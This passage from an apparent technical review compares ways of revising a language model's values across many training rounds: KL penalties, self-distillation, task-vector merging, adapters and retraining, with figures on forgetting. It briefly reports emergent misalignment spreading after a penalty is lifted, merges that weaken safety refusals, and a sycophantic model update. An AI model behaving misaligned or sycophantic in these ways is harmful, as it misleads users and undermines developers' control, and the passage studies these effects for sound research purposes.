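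### Harmless lessons that the penalty blocks

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether each defence interfered with harmless training, using OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems they built in which the symbols change meaning. In one version, + means multiply and × means add, so "4 + 2" equals 8. The original model got at most 1% of the problems right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its scores to 30–38%, depending on the version. With a KL penalty of 0.1, its scores did not change from the original model's, but it still learned under every other defence.

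The penalty did no harm when the symbols kept their normal meanings. Nor did it hurt on questions in Faroese, where accuracy rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty and to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. The difficulty seems to arise when training has to overturn answers the model already gives with high confidence, rather than when it teaches something new. Deliberately reversing a firm moral judgement would be more like OpSwap than like the Faroese task.

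The written formula doesn't fully explain why the penalty blocked OpSwap completely. If the original model gives the new answer a probability of 0.0001 and the penalty weight is 0.1, the best trade-off for a single token would still raise that probability to about 0.89. The effective penalty may have been much stronger than the formula implies, for example if the code summed the divergence over a whole answer but averaged the main loss over its tokens. If so, a weight that works in one training setup could be far too strong or too weak in another.

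In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the penalty slowed learning more gradually as its weight increased. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters improved from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a penalty weight of 0.1. At 0.3 it reached 78%, and at 1.0 it finished at 61%, below where it began.

### After the penalty is lifted

A KL penalty might restrain a model only while it is applied. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., 2026), which Kaczér and colleagues cite, also used a KL penalty to keep the effects of harmful training narrow. This worked, but the misalignment spread after a little more training without the penalty.

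Soligo and colleagues found that broad misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than narrow misalignment and is more stable, which makes it easier to induce. The penalty discourages the broad solution, so training settles on the narrow one. Once the penalty is removed, nothing keeps the model at the narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues tried many learning schedules without finding a comparable narrow solution, which gives this account some indirect support.

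This is a serious weakness for a model that will be trained again. A developer could use a penalty to keep a value edit narrow and check that nothing else had changed, but the edit could still spread when someone else fine-tuned the model on related material, even if that training introduced no new harmful behaviour. However, Soligo and colleagues' finding concerns harmful advice, and it may not hold for value edits whose training data include examples of where the old judgement still applies.

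### Does self-distillation limit drift?

*On-policy self-distillation* also uses a version of the model as a reference, but this version serves as a teacher. The model answers a prompt, and the teacher processes the same answer with extra information, such as a correct solution. The model then trains to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. Researchers hoped that training the model on its own answers would reduce forgetting.

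Wang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, training it in turn on mathematics, science, software tool use, and coding. They compared a frozen teacher with one that moved 5% of the way towards the current model after every step. They also tested GRPO without its KL penalty. The table shows the average score on ten benchmarks after each stage.

| Training | Start | Mathematics | Science | Tool use | Coding |
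|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 61.6 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| Self-distillation, frozen teacher | 61.6 | 64.3 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 52.6 |
| Self-distillation, moving teacher | 61.6 | 60.6 | 55.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

With a frozen teacher, the model did well for two stages and then lost much of its earlier ability. Its score on one tool-use test ended at 10%, down from 49% before any training. With a moving teacher, the model collapsed in the third stage and endlessly repeated "\boxed", a formatting command that the earlier mathematics and science tasks had used to mark final answers. The teacher's weights followed the model's, so as the model produced the command more often, the teacher assigned it more probability, which reinforced the repetition.

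During the collapse, the divergence between the model and its teacher fell sharply because both had degraded together. A model can therefore have a low divergence from a moving reference even when it has completely lost its abilities. Changing the order of the tasks only partly prevented the damage.

Resetting the teacher periodically worked better than moving it continuously, at least within the mathematics stage. When Wang and colleagues refreshed the teacher every ten steps and froze it in between, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 71.8, even though the teacher moved about as far overall. Replacing the teacher completely at each reset raised the average to 72.9, compared with 71.9 for a teacher that stayed frozen throughout.

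Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why self-distillation can cause unnecessary drift. Suppose a model gives correct answers half the time, split equally between two styles, and training raises its accuracy to 90%. The smallest change that achieves this produces each style 45% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from the original model. A teacher that has seen a solution in one style might instead push the model to 85% in that style and 5% in the other, which raises the divergence to 0.80 nats. The extra movement doesn't improve accuracy and may disturb other behaviour.

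GRPO's success without a KL penalty suggests that an explicit penalty isn't always necessary, which fits other evidence that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. But self-distillation also trained on the model's own answers, so training on them can't be enough by itself to prevent drift. Self-distillation also used a learning rate ten times higher than GRPO's, which is a large confounder when comparing the two. The difference between the two kinds of teacher is more convincing because both used the same learning rate. All the tasks trained skills with checkable answers, not values.

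### Which prompts does the penalty cover?

Even if the penalty always compares the model with the original, it counts changes only on the prompts used to calculate it. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) shows this in its objective, which is an average over a distribution of prompts. If those prompts are all about medicine, a change in the model's answers about punishment adds nothing to the penalty unless its medical answers also change.

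Kaczér and colleagues computed their penalty only on the harmful training data, yet it greatly reduced misalignment on unrelated questions. The activation shifts that Zhang and colleagues measured suggest that the unwanted change affects both kinds of prompt in similar ways. If so, limiting the change on the training prompts would also limit it elsewhere. A change that appears only in certain situations would be harder to prevent this way.

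Averages can also hide a large change on a few prompts. Suppose a model's probability of calling an act wrong falls from 95% to 5% on one prompt. The divergence on that prompt is 2.65 nats. If the developer averages over 1,000 prompts and the other 999 show no change, the average is less than 0.003 nats, well within the limit of 0.01 per round in the Gaussian example. Adding more ordinary prompts would lower the average further.

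A developer could calculate a separate penalty on moral questions and limit the largest change as well as the average. For questions that no revision was meant to affect, the penalty could always measure change from the original model. For questions covered by a deliberate revision, it could measure change from the model that passed the checks after that revision. This would avoid both gradually losing untouched values and pulling the model back towards judgements the developer meant to change. None of these studies tested such a split.

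## Is it safer to merge changes, or keep them separate, than to stack them?

Every method so far trains each change on top of the last. A developer could instead train the changes separately and merge them, keep them outside the model's main weights, or retrain from an early checkpoint whenever the specification changes. Most experiments on these alternatives concern skills, a few concern safety training, and none compares all three on a series of value revisions.

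### Adding changes to a common starting model

The simplest kind of merging is *task arithmetic*, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. The developer trains a fresh copy of the same starting model for each change, then computes its task vector τ by subtracting the starting weights from the trained ones. The merged model is

θ_merged = θ_start + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

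where λ is a scaling factor that the developer sets by testing. The order of the changes doesn't affect the sum. To withdraw a change, the developer leaves out its vector and rebuilds the model. Stacked training doesn't allow this, because the later rounds have already adjusted to the earlier change.

Subtracting a task vector can reduce a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered the toxic share only to 1.8%. In image classifiers, adding two task vectors kept 98.9% of the accuracy of separate specialised models, while adding eight kept at most 91.2%.

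Starting every change from the same weights removes one cause of cumulative damage, because later changes can't grow larger in response to earlier ones, as locate-then-edit updates do. The changes still interfere with each other, because their side effects on an unrelated answer add up.

Task arithmetic also doesn't work for revisions that respond to earlier ones. Suppose a first revision makes a model too cautious, and the developer wants a second to correct this. The starting model isn't too cautious, so training the second revision from it would teach no correction. The developer has to train the second revision on top of the first, or replace the first.

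### How TIES settles disagreements

Two task vectors can move the same weight in opposite directions. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found that such conflicts occur even between two models and become more common as the number of models grows. Their method has three steps:

1. Keep the largest 20% of the values in each task vector and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining values and take the sign of the total.
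3. Average only the values that have that sign, ignoring zeros.

Suppose change A makes a model franker about bad news and change B makes it gentler with people in distress. This example has only three weights, so the first step keeps the two largest values in each vector instead of the largest 20%.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Change B | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
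| Sum | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| A after trimming | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| TIES | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Averaging roughly halves the main change to weights 1 and 3, although A and B don't conflict there. On weight 2 it nearly cancels both changes. Adding the vectors avoids the halving but not the cancellation. TIES preserves the main changes to weights 1 and 3 almost fully, but on weight 2 it keeps all of A's change and none of B's. It selects A's change only because it is larger, which may reflect how much training data A had, and the developer might well consider B more important.

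On a set of language tasks, T5-Large scored 59.6 when merged by averaging, 73.3 by task arithmetic and 76.9 by TIES. A model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1, and separate models for each task had a mean score of 88.8. TIES recovered much of what averaging lost, but joint training still did far better on these skills.

### Averaging a model with its earlier self

Merging can also mean averaging a model's weights from before and after one round of training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used this to reduce the *alignment tax*, the loss of skills that can accompany preference training. When they trained OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, its translation and reading comprehension got worse as its reward rose.

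Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and skills than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA and distillation. It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much replayed pretraining data as preference data. Lin and colleagues then let the averaging ratio differ between the lower, middle and upper layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, this raised the win rate on a helpfulness test from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. These gains are small and come from a single round of training.

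Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, merged models over several rounds of preference training on Gemma 7B. In each round they trained two copies separately, with a KL penalty whose anchor slowly followed the model, then merged them by *spherical interpolation*, which preserves the length of the task vectors. For two perpendicular vectors of length 1, an ordinary average has length 0.71, while spherical interpolation gives length 1. They kept only 30% of the merged model's change from the round's starting point and began the next round from there.

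Human-style preference scores against the model Mixtral 8x7B were 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17 after the five rounds, where a positive score favours WARP. Scores stopped improving after the third round, but the model didn't collapse. The third-round model scored 31.0% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 25.6% for the latest official release of Gemma 7B. All five rounds used the same reward, so the results don't show whether an earlier value would survive a later one that conflicts with it.

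Whether this kind of averaging limits drift depends on which earlier model the developer averages with. Suppose each round keeps 30% of its change. If the developer averages with the previous round's model, that 30% stays in the weights, and five equal changes in one direction add up to 1.5 times one full change. Averaging with the original model in every round would limit the total to less than half of one full change, but it would also shrink the first change again in each later round, leaving only 0.2% of it after five rounds. A fixed KL anchor has much the same drawback.

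Averaging an instruction-tuned model's weights with those of its base model can also weaken safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports results from merging instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their respective base models. As the share of base weights rose, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell and then levelled off near the base models' scores. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, but averaging weights doesn't guarantee this, because a merged model can behave differently from both of the models it combines.

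### Merging one change after another

A developer may also merge each change into the current model as it arrives, without keeping the earlier task vectors. This can bias the model towards recent changes. If every merge gives equal weight to the old model and the new change, the first of ten changes ends up with a weight of 1/512, or about 0.2%. Merging all ten at once would give each 10%.

In *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation*, Shin, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this loss of earlier tasks "task balance collapse". They compared sequential merging with stacked fine-tuning on image classification. The table shows average accuracy for the smallest of their three models.

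| Method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 56.9% | 55.6% |
| A separate model for each task | 90.4% | 89.3% | 89.8% |
| Stacked fine-tuning | 79.8% | 67.4% | 62.6% |
| Sequential task arithmetic | 67.5% | 66.5% | 60.6% |
| OPCM (merges new changes along unused directions) | 75.5% | 71.9% | 65.7% |
| GS3R | 82.7% | 78.7% | 72.7% |

Simple merging was therefore no safer than stacking. Shin and colleagues' method, GS3R, did better at every length, but its accuracy still fell by 10 points between 8 and 20 tasks. It uses singular value decomposition to split the merged change back into separate tasks. This works because the directions of one task are perpendicular to each other, while those of different tasks usually aren't. GS3R then divides the directions equally among the tasks, so in a matrix with 768 directions, 8 tasks would get 96 each, but 20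 would get only 38.

Much of this difficulty comes from assuming that the earlier models are no longer available. A developer revising its own model could store every task vector and merge them all again after each revision. That would remove the bias towards recent changes, but not the conflicts between changes.

Merging can do far more damage to language models that act as agents. *BACAM* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) merged four specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one each for web shopping, tool use, information search and tasks in a simulated household. The specialists averaged a 64% success rate on their own tasks, while the best standard merge reached 41% and OPCM reached 27%. No standard merge succeeded on more than 2% of the tool-use tasks, compared with 30% for the specialist and 7% for the original model. With Llama-3.1-8B, every standard merge scored zero on tool use.

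Li, Xiong and colleagues' method, BACAM, reached 63% on Qwen. For each weight, it learns a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the weight moves from the current model towards the new specialist. To learn these numbers, BACAM runs the merged model on old and new tasks, rewards it for matching the specialist on the new task, and limits its KL divergence from the current model on each old one. The results still depended on the order of merging, with averages from 56% to 63% across four orders.

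BACAM is closer to on-policy training with a KL limit than to simple arithmetic on weights. It needs access to the old tasks, and its average fell to 44% when it had one practice episode per task instead of 20. Its anchor also moves after every merge, so small losses could accumulate unnoticed. The experiment suggests that merging without checking behaviour is risky, but it tested only four skills and no values.

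### Can a merge damage safety?

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-point scale and another to refuse attempts to get around its safety rules. They then merged the two copies, giving each equal weight.

| Model | Correct grades | Attacks refused | Harmless requests accepted |
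|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average of the two | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES (randomly drops changes first) | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Refusal survived every merge, while grading almost disappeared. The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.011), so a general conflict in direction can't explain the loss. But the refusal vector was four to five times as large as the grading vector in every layer. When the two vectors' signs conflicted, TIES kept the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time, as it did with change A's sign in the worked example.

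Size isn't the whole explanation. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to match the 9,000 grading examples, grading accuracy was still only 10.5% with averaging and 0.4% with TIES. DARE-TIES reached 20.0% but refused only 29.2% of attacks. Rescaling the original task vectors to equal lengths would test the size explanation more directly, but they haven't tried that yet.

The grading scores may also exaggerate how much the models forgot. If the four grades were equally common, guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so scores near zero suggest that the merged models often refused or answered in another form instead of giving a grade. They may still have recognised harm, but a developer who relies on the grades couldn't use the merged models either way.

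Testing each change separately wouldn't have revealed this problem. Choudhary and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, which found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends testing merged models for new weaknesses and checking whether their safety varies with their ability. A developer would have to repeat those tests after every rebuild, even one that only removes a change.

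### Changes kept outside the main weights

SERAC, GRACE and WISE decide in different ways when a stored edit applies. SERAC stores a list of edits and uses a classifier to check whether a prompt falls within the scope of any of them. If it does, a second model answers with that edit included in its input. Otherwise, the original model answers.

For each edit, GRACE stores the internal state that the prompt produced in one layer, a replacement output, and a radius. When a new prompt produces a state within that radius of the stored one, GRACE uses the replacement output. WISE trains a copy of one weight matrix. For each prompt, it compares the outputs of the copy and the original, and uses the copy if they differ by more than a threshold.

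Keeping edits separate protects unrelated behaviour only if the router, which decides when to apply an edit, is accurate. In the realistic test of 1,000 factual edits, GRACE protected unrelated answers but hardly ever used the new facts, and WISE did badly at both. SERAC did better on CounterMoral's moral edits, but those were single edits.

Routing works better for facts than for values that should apply everywhere. A router can recognise a question about the Eiffel Tower's location fairly easily, but honesty can matter when a model reviews code, discusses a diagnosis or summarises a contract, even if nobody mentions it. If a router applied a value correctly in 95% of replies, with independent errors, it would get every reply right in only 36% of 20-reply conversations, so the model's values could change partway through. The developer could leave the value switched on permanently, but then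 the router would have no purpose. Several permanent additions to the same layer would also interfere with each other, much as merged task vectors do.

An adapter that users or developers switch on deliberately avoids errors in automatic routing. LoRA can work this way, and it carried moral edits over to rewordings well. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built an adapter with adjustable strength. They added a trainable copy of the model's first layer and froze the original weights. Each prompt passes through the model once with the adapter and once without it, and the model combines the two sets of scores for the next token:

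combined scores = λ × (scores with adapter) + (1 − λ) × (scores without adapter)

Setting λ to 0 restores the original behaviour exactly. Setting it to 2 approximates training with half the KL penalty, so a developer can change the strength without retraining.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 3.1% at λ = 0 to 20.5% at λ = 1, about the same as with full preference training. On Qwen2.5-7B, raising λ from 1 to 2 increased the win rate, which measures single answers, from 25.7% to 31.0%, but lowered the score for the second turn of a conversation from 6.7 to 5.6 out of 10. The two passes also slow the model down.

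Storing edits separately prevents them from accumulating in the original weights and makes them easy to withdraw. But if two edits that apply to the same prompt conflict, a router, a mixing rule or the developer still has to resolve the conflict. Zhu and colleagues tested one adapter at a time, so their results don't show how well several adapters would work together.

### Starting again from a clean checkpoint

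The developer can also return to a checkpoint from before any value training and train it on the full revised specification. This removes all the old weight changes, including any left over from values the developer has since reversed. Earlier revisions can't fade without further training, because the new training data covers everything still in force. In the LifeAlign experiments, joint training did far better than unprotected sequential training. On T5-Large, it did far better than TIES.

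The main drawback is the extra training. Suppose 50 revisions each add one unit of training data. Stacking them takes 50 units of training, while retraining on all the data so far after every revision takes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 units, about 25 times as much. Retraining only after every tenth revision takes 150 units, three times as much as stacking, but the developer would have to wait for some revisions or apply them temporarily with an adapter.

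Restarting from a checkpoint before the old value training may also mean repeating compute-heavy training in other skills. Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that reproducing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training, even on a model with only 1.5 billion weights, would take at least 70,000 A100 GPU hours, or about three days on 1,000 GPUs. A larger model would need much more compute, though value training alone could take far less.

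There is little public evidence that developers retrain this way. The closest is OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which doesn't make clear whether each update started again from the base model. If it did, starting again wasn't enough to prevent the sycophancy.

Retraining moves conflicts between revisions into the specification and the training data. If an act is labeled wrong in old examples and acceptable in new ones, the model will learn some mixture of the two unless someone removes the old examples. Retraining can also lose values that nobody wrote down. An earlier model may have been patient with confused users because of one dataset, and a new run could lose that trait without breaking any stated rule.

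Old drift can also return through the training data if an earlier model writes or scores the answers. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues showed how errors can build up this way. They trained a small reasoning model to imitate an exaggerated version of an already trained one, which made its reasoning shorter. They then used the result to build the next target, again relative to the original model. Over three rounds, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 37.5% to 29.2% and then 14.6%.

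In theory, each round doubles the exaggeration, so the third should match a single round with λ = 8. But single rounds with λ = 5 and λ = 10 scored 31.3% and 29.6%, about twice the third round's score, so the repeated imitation itself probably caused much of the loss. This experiment tested reasoning, but the same could happen if each revised model wrote the examples of good values for the next. A developer who retrains from a clean checkpoint should therefore check those examples against the specification instead of assuming that the last model's answers reflect it accurately.

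## Which measurements predict loss of ability?

A developer who revises a model many times can't rerun every test of its abilities after each change, so a quick measurement that predicts loss of ability would be useful. The candidates are the size of the change in the weights, the change in the activations, the divergence between the old and new outputs, perplexity on ordinary text, and scores on a few benchmarks. The studies below edited facts or trained models in skills such as mathematics, and none of them tested these measurements on a series of value edits.

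### Perplexity as a sign of collapse

In a 2024 study of single edits that ruin a model, Yang and colleagues proposed measuring perplexity instead of running full tests. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/37 would have a perplexity of 37, which is roughly Llama-2-7B's perplexity on their sample of text before editing.

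To check that perplexity rises as ability falls, they used edits to make 23 damaged versions of each of three models. Twenty versions of each model had perplexities spread between the original level and 1,000, and the other three had far higher ones. Scores on tests of common sense, word prediction and question answering generally fell as perplexity rose. The number of sentences used to measure perplexity made little difference, so 50 sentences were enough for a quick check.

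The standard locality test was much less reliable. One edit to GPT-2 XL, which made Microsoft the manufacturer of an Apple product, got a perfect locality score even though perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275 and accuracy on a test of physical common sense was 55%, close to guessing. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, scored zero for locality but left perplexity and accuracy on the common-sense test unchanged.

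Yang and colleagues' perplexity threshold of 1,000 for collapse is too high for an early warning. The 107 ordinary MEMIT edits that cut Llama-2's accuracy on open factual questions to nearly zero raised its perplexity only from 37 to 100. A developer would do better to watch for any clear rise above the original level. Perplexity is still a coarse measure, and Yang and colleagues recommend it only for spotting drastic changes.

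### The search for a finer measurement

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts milder forgetting. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which uses answers from another source, with reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning on the language model, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty.

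The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Six benchmarks tested the language model's older skills, including common sense, instruction following and coding. For the robot, the older skill was opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning left these skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them, most severely when the new task was mathematics. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off after supervised fine-tuning on chemistry.

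Finding the best predictor required hundreds more runs, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version of the problem called ParityMNIST. A small network is shown a handwritten digit and must answer with any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different patterns of answers give perfect accuracy. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising pictures of clothing. Then they trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

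The table shows how well each measurement predicted that loss. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL (from the original model to the fine-tuned one) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL (from the fine-tuned model to the original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in output probabilities) | 0.80 |
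| Weight change, spectral norm (the most it can stretch any input) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task (Fisher) | 0.58 |
| Output change, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 distance (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the output divergences on the new task, so a developer could use them without testing older skills. Forward KL increases more than reverse KL when a model loses a rare answer. If training cuts an answer's probability from 5% to 0.05%, forward KL is 0.18 nats and reverse KL is only 0.05. This difference hardly mattered in the toy experiment, where both directions predicted forgetting well.

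In the language models, forward KL predicted loss of ability with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates. They published the full comparison only for the toy network, so it is less clear how far KL outperforms weight change in a language model.

### Why training on a model's own answers moves it less

Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a short style 40% of the time and in a long style 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. If training rewards every correct answer equally and eliminates the wrong ones, the two styles can keep their proportions and rise to 80% and 20%. The reverse KL from the original model is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the least possible for a model that is always right. If a teacher's examples are all in the long style, supervised training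 pushes the model towards using only that style, and the reverse KL would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if it did.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, converge on the closest correct solution when answers are scored only as right or wrong. They acknowledge that the proof relies on conditions neural networks don't fully meet.

They also tested whether the benefit came from learning to avoid wrong answers. On the chemistry task, they compared four methods, which used either fresh answers from the model or fixed answers, each with and without wrong examples. The two methods that used fresh answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they included wrong examples.

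In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Supervised fine-tuning raised the Countdown score by 25.5 points but lowered scores on other tests by an average of 36.4. GRPO raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points with no average loss on the other tests. Two of those other tests measured safety, so the averages mix safety with skill. In most cases, removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference.

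They also found that training on correct answers collected once from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but collecting new ones from the current model before each pass through the data greatly reduced it. Even new answers don't always prevent loss of ability, as the collapse under self-distillation showed.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the KL explanation with what they call an *oracle*. If staying close to the original model prevents forgetting, supervised training with labels that keep the model close should work as well as reinforcement learning. For each digit in the toy task, they calculated the always-correct distribution closest to the original model's, then drew the training labels from it. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the divergence deliberately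 and forgetting changed with it, but they ran this test only on the toy network.

The advantage of reinforcement learning may shrink when the desired answers are unlike anything the model already says. In a simple simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting as the target distribution moved further from the starting one. Reversing a firm moral judgement could be one such case.

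### Where KL divergence predicts less well

Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across all their models, methods and tasks. The square of that correlation is 0.27, far below the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, although the 0.71 comes from a curved fit, which gives it an advantage.

In their detailed results for two small models, GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. They also compared two kinds of supervised training, one on the original model's own answers and one on answers from a larger model. The one with the higher KL caused more forgetting in only two of the six cases. KL therefore separated reinforcement learning from supervised training but did not predict which supervised method would cause more forgetting.

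KL also depended heavily on the task. With supervised training it was about 800 to 1,250 on Countdown and never above 62 on the other two tasks, but forgetting wasn't correspondingly worse on Countdown. Combining tasks with such different scales probably lowered the overall correlation. The scales also differ enough that a KL limit set on one task may not suit another.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested KL on models learning new information from two collections of documents, one of invented news that contradicted what the models knew and one of biomedical texts. The table shows the correlation between KL per token and the loss of two older skills.

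| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four biomedical correlations are negative, meaning that models further from the original tended to forget less. But each correlation is based on only six data points, so it would need to be above about 0.81 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and all four are well below that. The biomedical texts also generally caused less forgetting, so there was less forgetting to predict. These results neither support nor refute the KL account.

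*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) presents a third challenge, concluding that output divergence may not reliably show what a model has lost internally. The researchers looked for the *circuit* that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct uses to answer chemistry questions, meaning the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that determine its answers. The original circuit contained 297 heads, about 52% of the model's heads. After reinforcement learning, 68% of those 297 were still in the circuit, compared with 52% after supervised training. The reinforcement-learning model also kept more of its older skills, even though its KL was larger.

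But their experiment doesn't directly test *RL's Razor*, because they measured KL on the older skills instead of the new task and applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already gone through supervised training. The circuits are also hard to interpret. A random selection of heads as large as the supervised model's circuit would include about 46% of the heads in the original circuit, so an overlap of 52% is barely above chance. And because the circuits are for chemistry, they show little about how the model performs its older skills.

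Some researchers use KL as a stand-in for forgetting. *GFT* (2026) does so for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and finds that supervised fine-tuning produces both the largest KL and the worst benchmark losses, while GRPO stays close to the original model. But KL had already worked well for this comparison in *Retaining by Doing*.

KL may also indicate more serious damage. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that most of 48 ways of fine-tuning a model produced a KL between 0.02 and 0.3 per token, and that helpfulness collapsed beyond 0.3. The 0.3 threshold comes from a narrow set of experiments, so it may not hold for other models or data.

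### Weight norms and gross damage

Weight change correlates much more closely with collapse in factual editing than it did with forgetting in the toy experiment. But limiting weight growth only delayed MEMIT's collapse, so a stable weight norm doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its abilities.

*Evolution strategies* is a training method that tries random changes to all the weights and moves towards those that score well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10% from its best level with evolution strategies but stayed stable with GRPO. The HellaSwag score kept falling long after the Countdown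 score had levelled off at around 200 steps.

In this case, more weight change went with more forgetting, but moving the weights 1,000 times as far did only moderate harm. Abdi and colleagues also blame the number of weights changed, since GRPO left about 95% of them almost untouched. In their own earlier experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of sparsity came from rounding. Their number format was too coarse to record small updates, and a finer one removed the sparsity without changing the model's performance.

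These findings may be compatible if weight norms indicate gross damage and KL ranks milder forgetting, but none of these studies tested that conjecture. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights move only slightly, and the harm depends mostly on the direction of the change. KL can reflect this because it measures the effect on the model's outputs. After thousands of edits, a layer may have grown large enough to overwhelm the others. The sharp loss of helpfulness beyond a KL of 0.3 suggests that the two measures' roles overlap. A direct test would record norms, KL and general ability throughout the same long run of edits.

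In such a test, a developer would need to measure KL on unrelated prompts to detect damage, because a successful edit to a fact or a firm moral judgement unavoidably produces a large KL on its own prompts. Suppose the original model answers "Paris" 90% of the time when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, and an edit reduces this to 0.1%. The forward KL on that prompt is at least 5.9 nats, even if the edit changes nothing else. Measuring KL on the new task works when the task has many possible solutions and some stay closer to the original model than others.

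### Predicting the loss of individual facts

All the measurements so far describe the model as a whole. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to estimate the risk to each fact before training began. They tracked each fact's *margin*, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. The model forgets the fact when the margin falls below zero.

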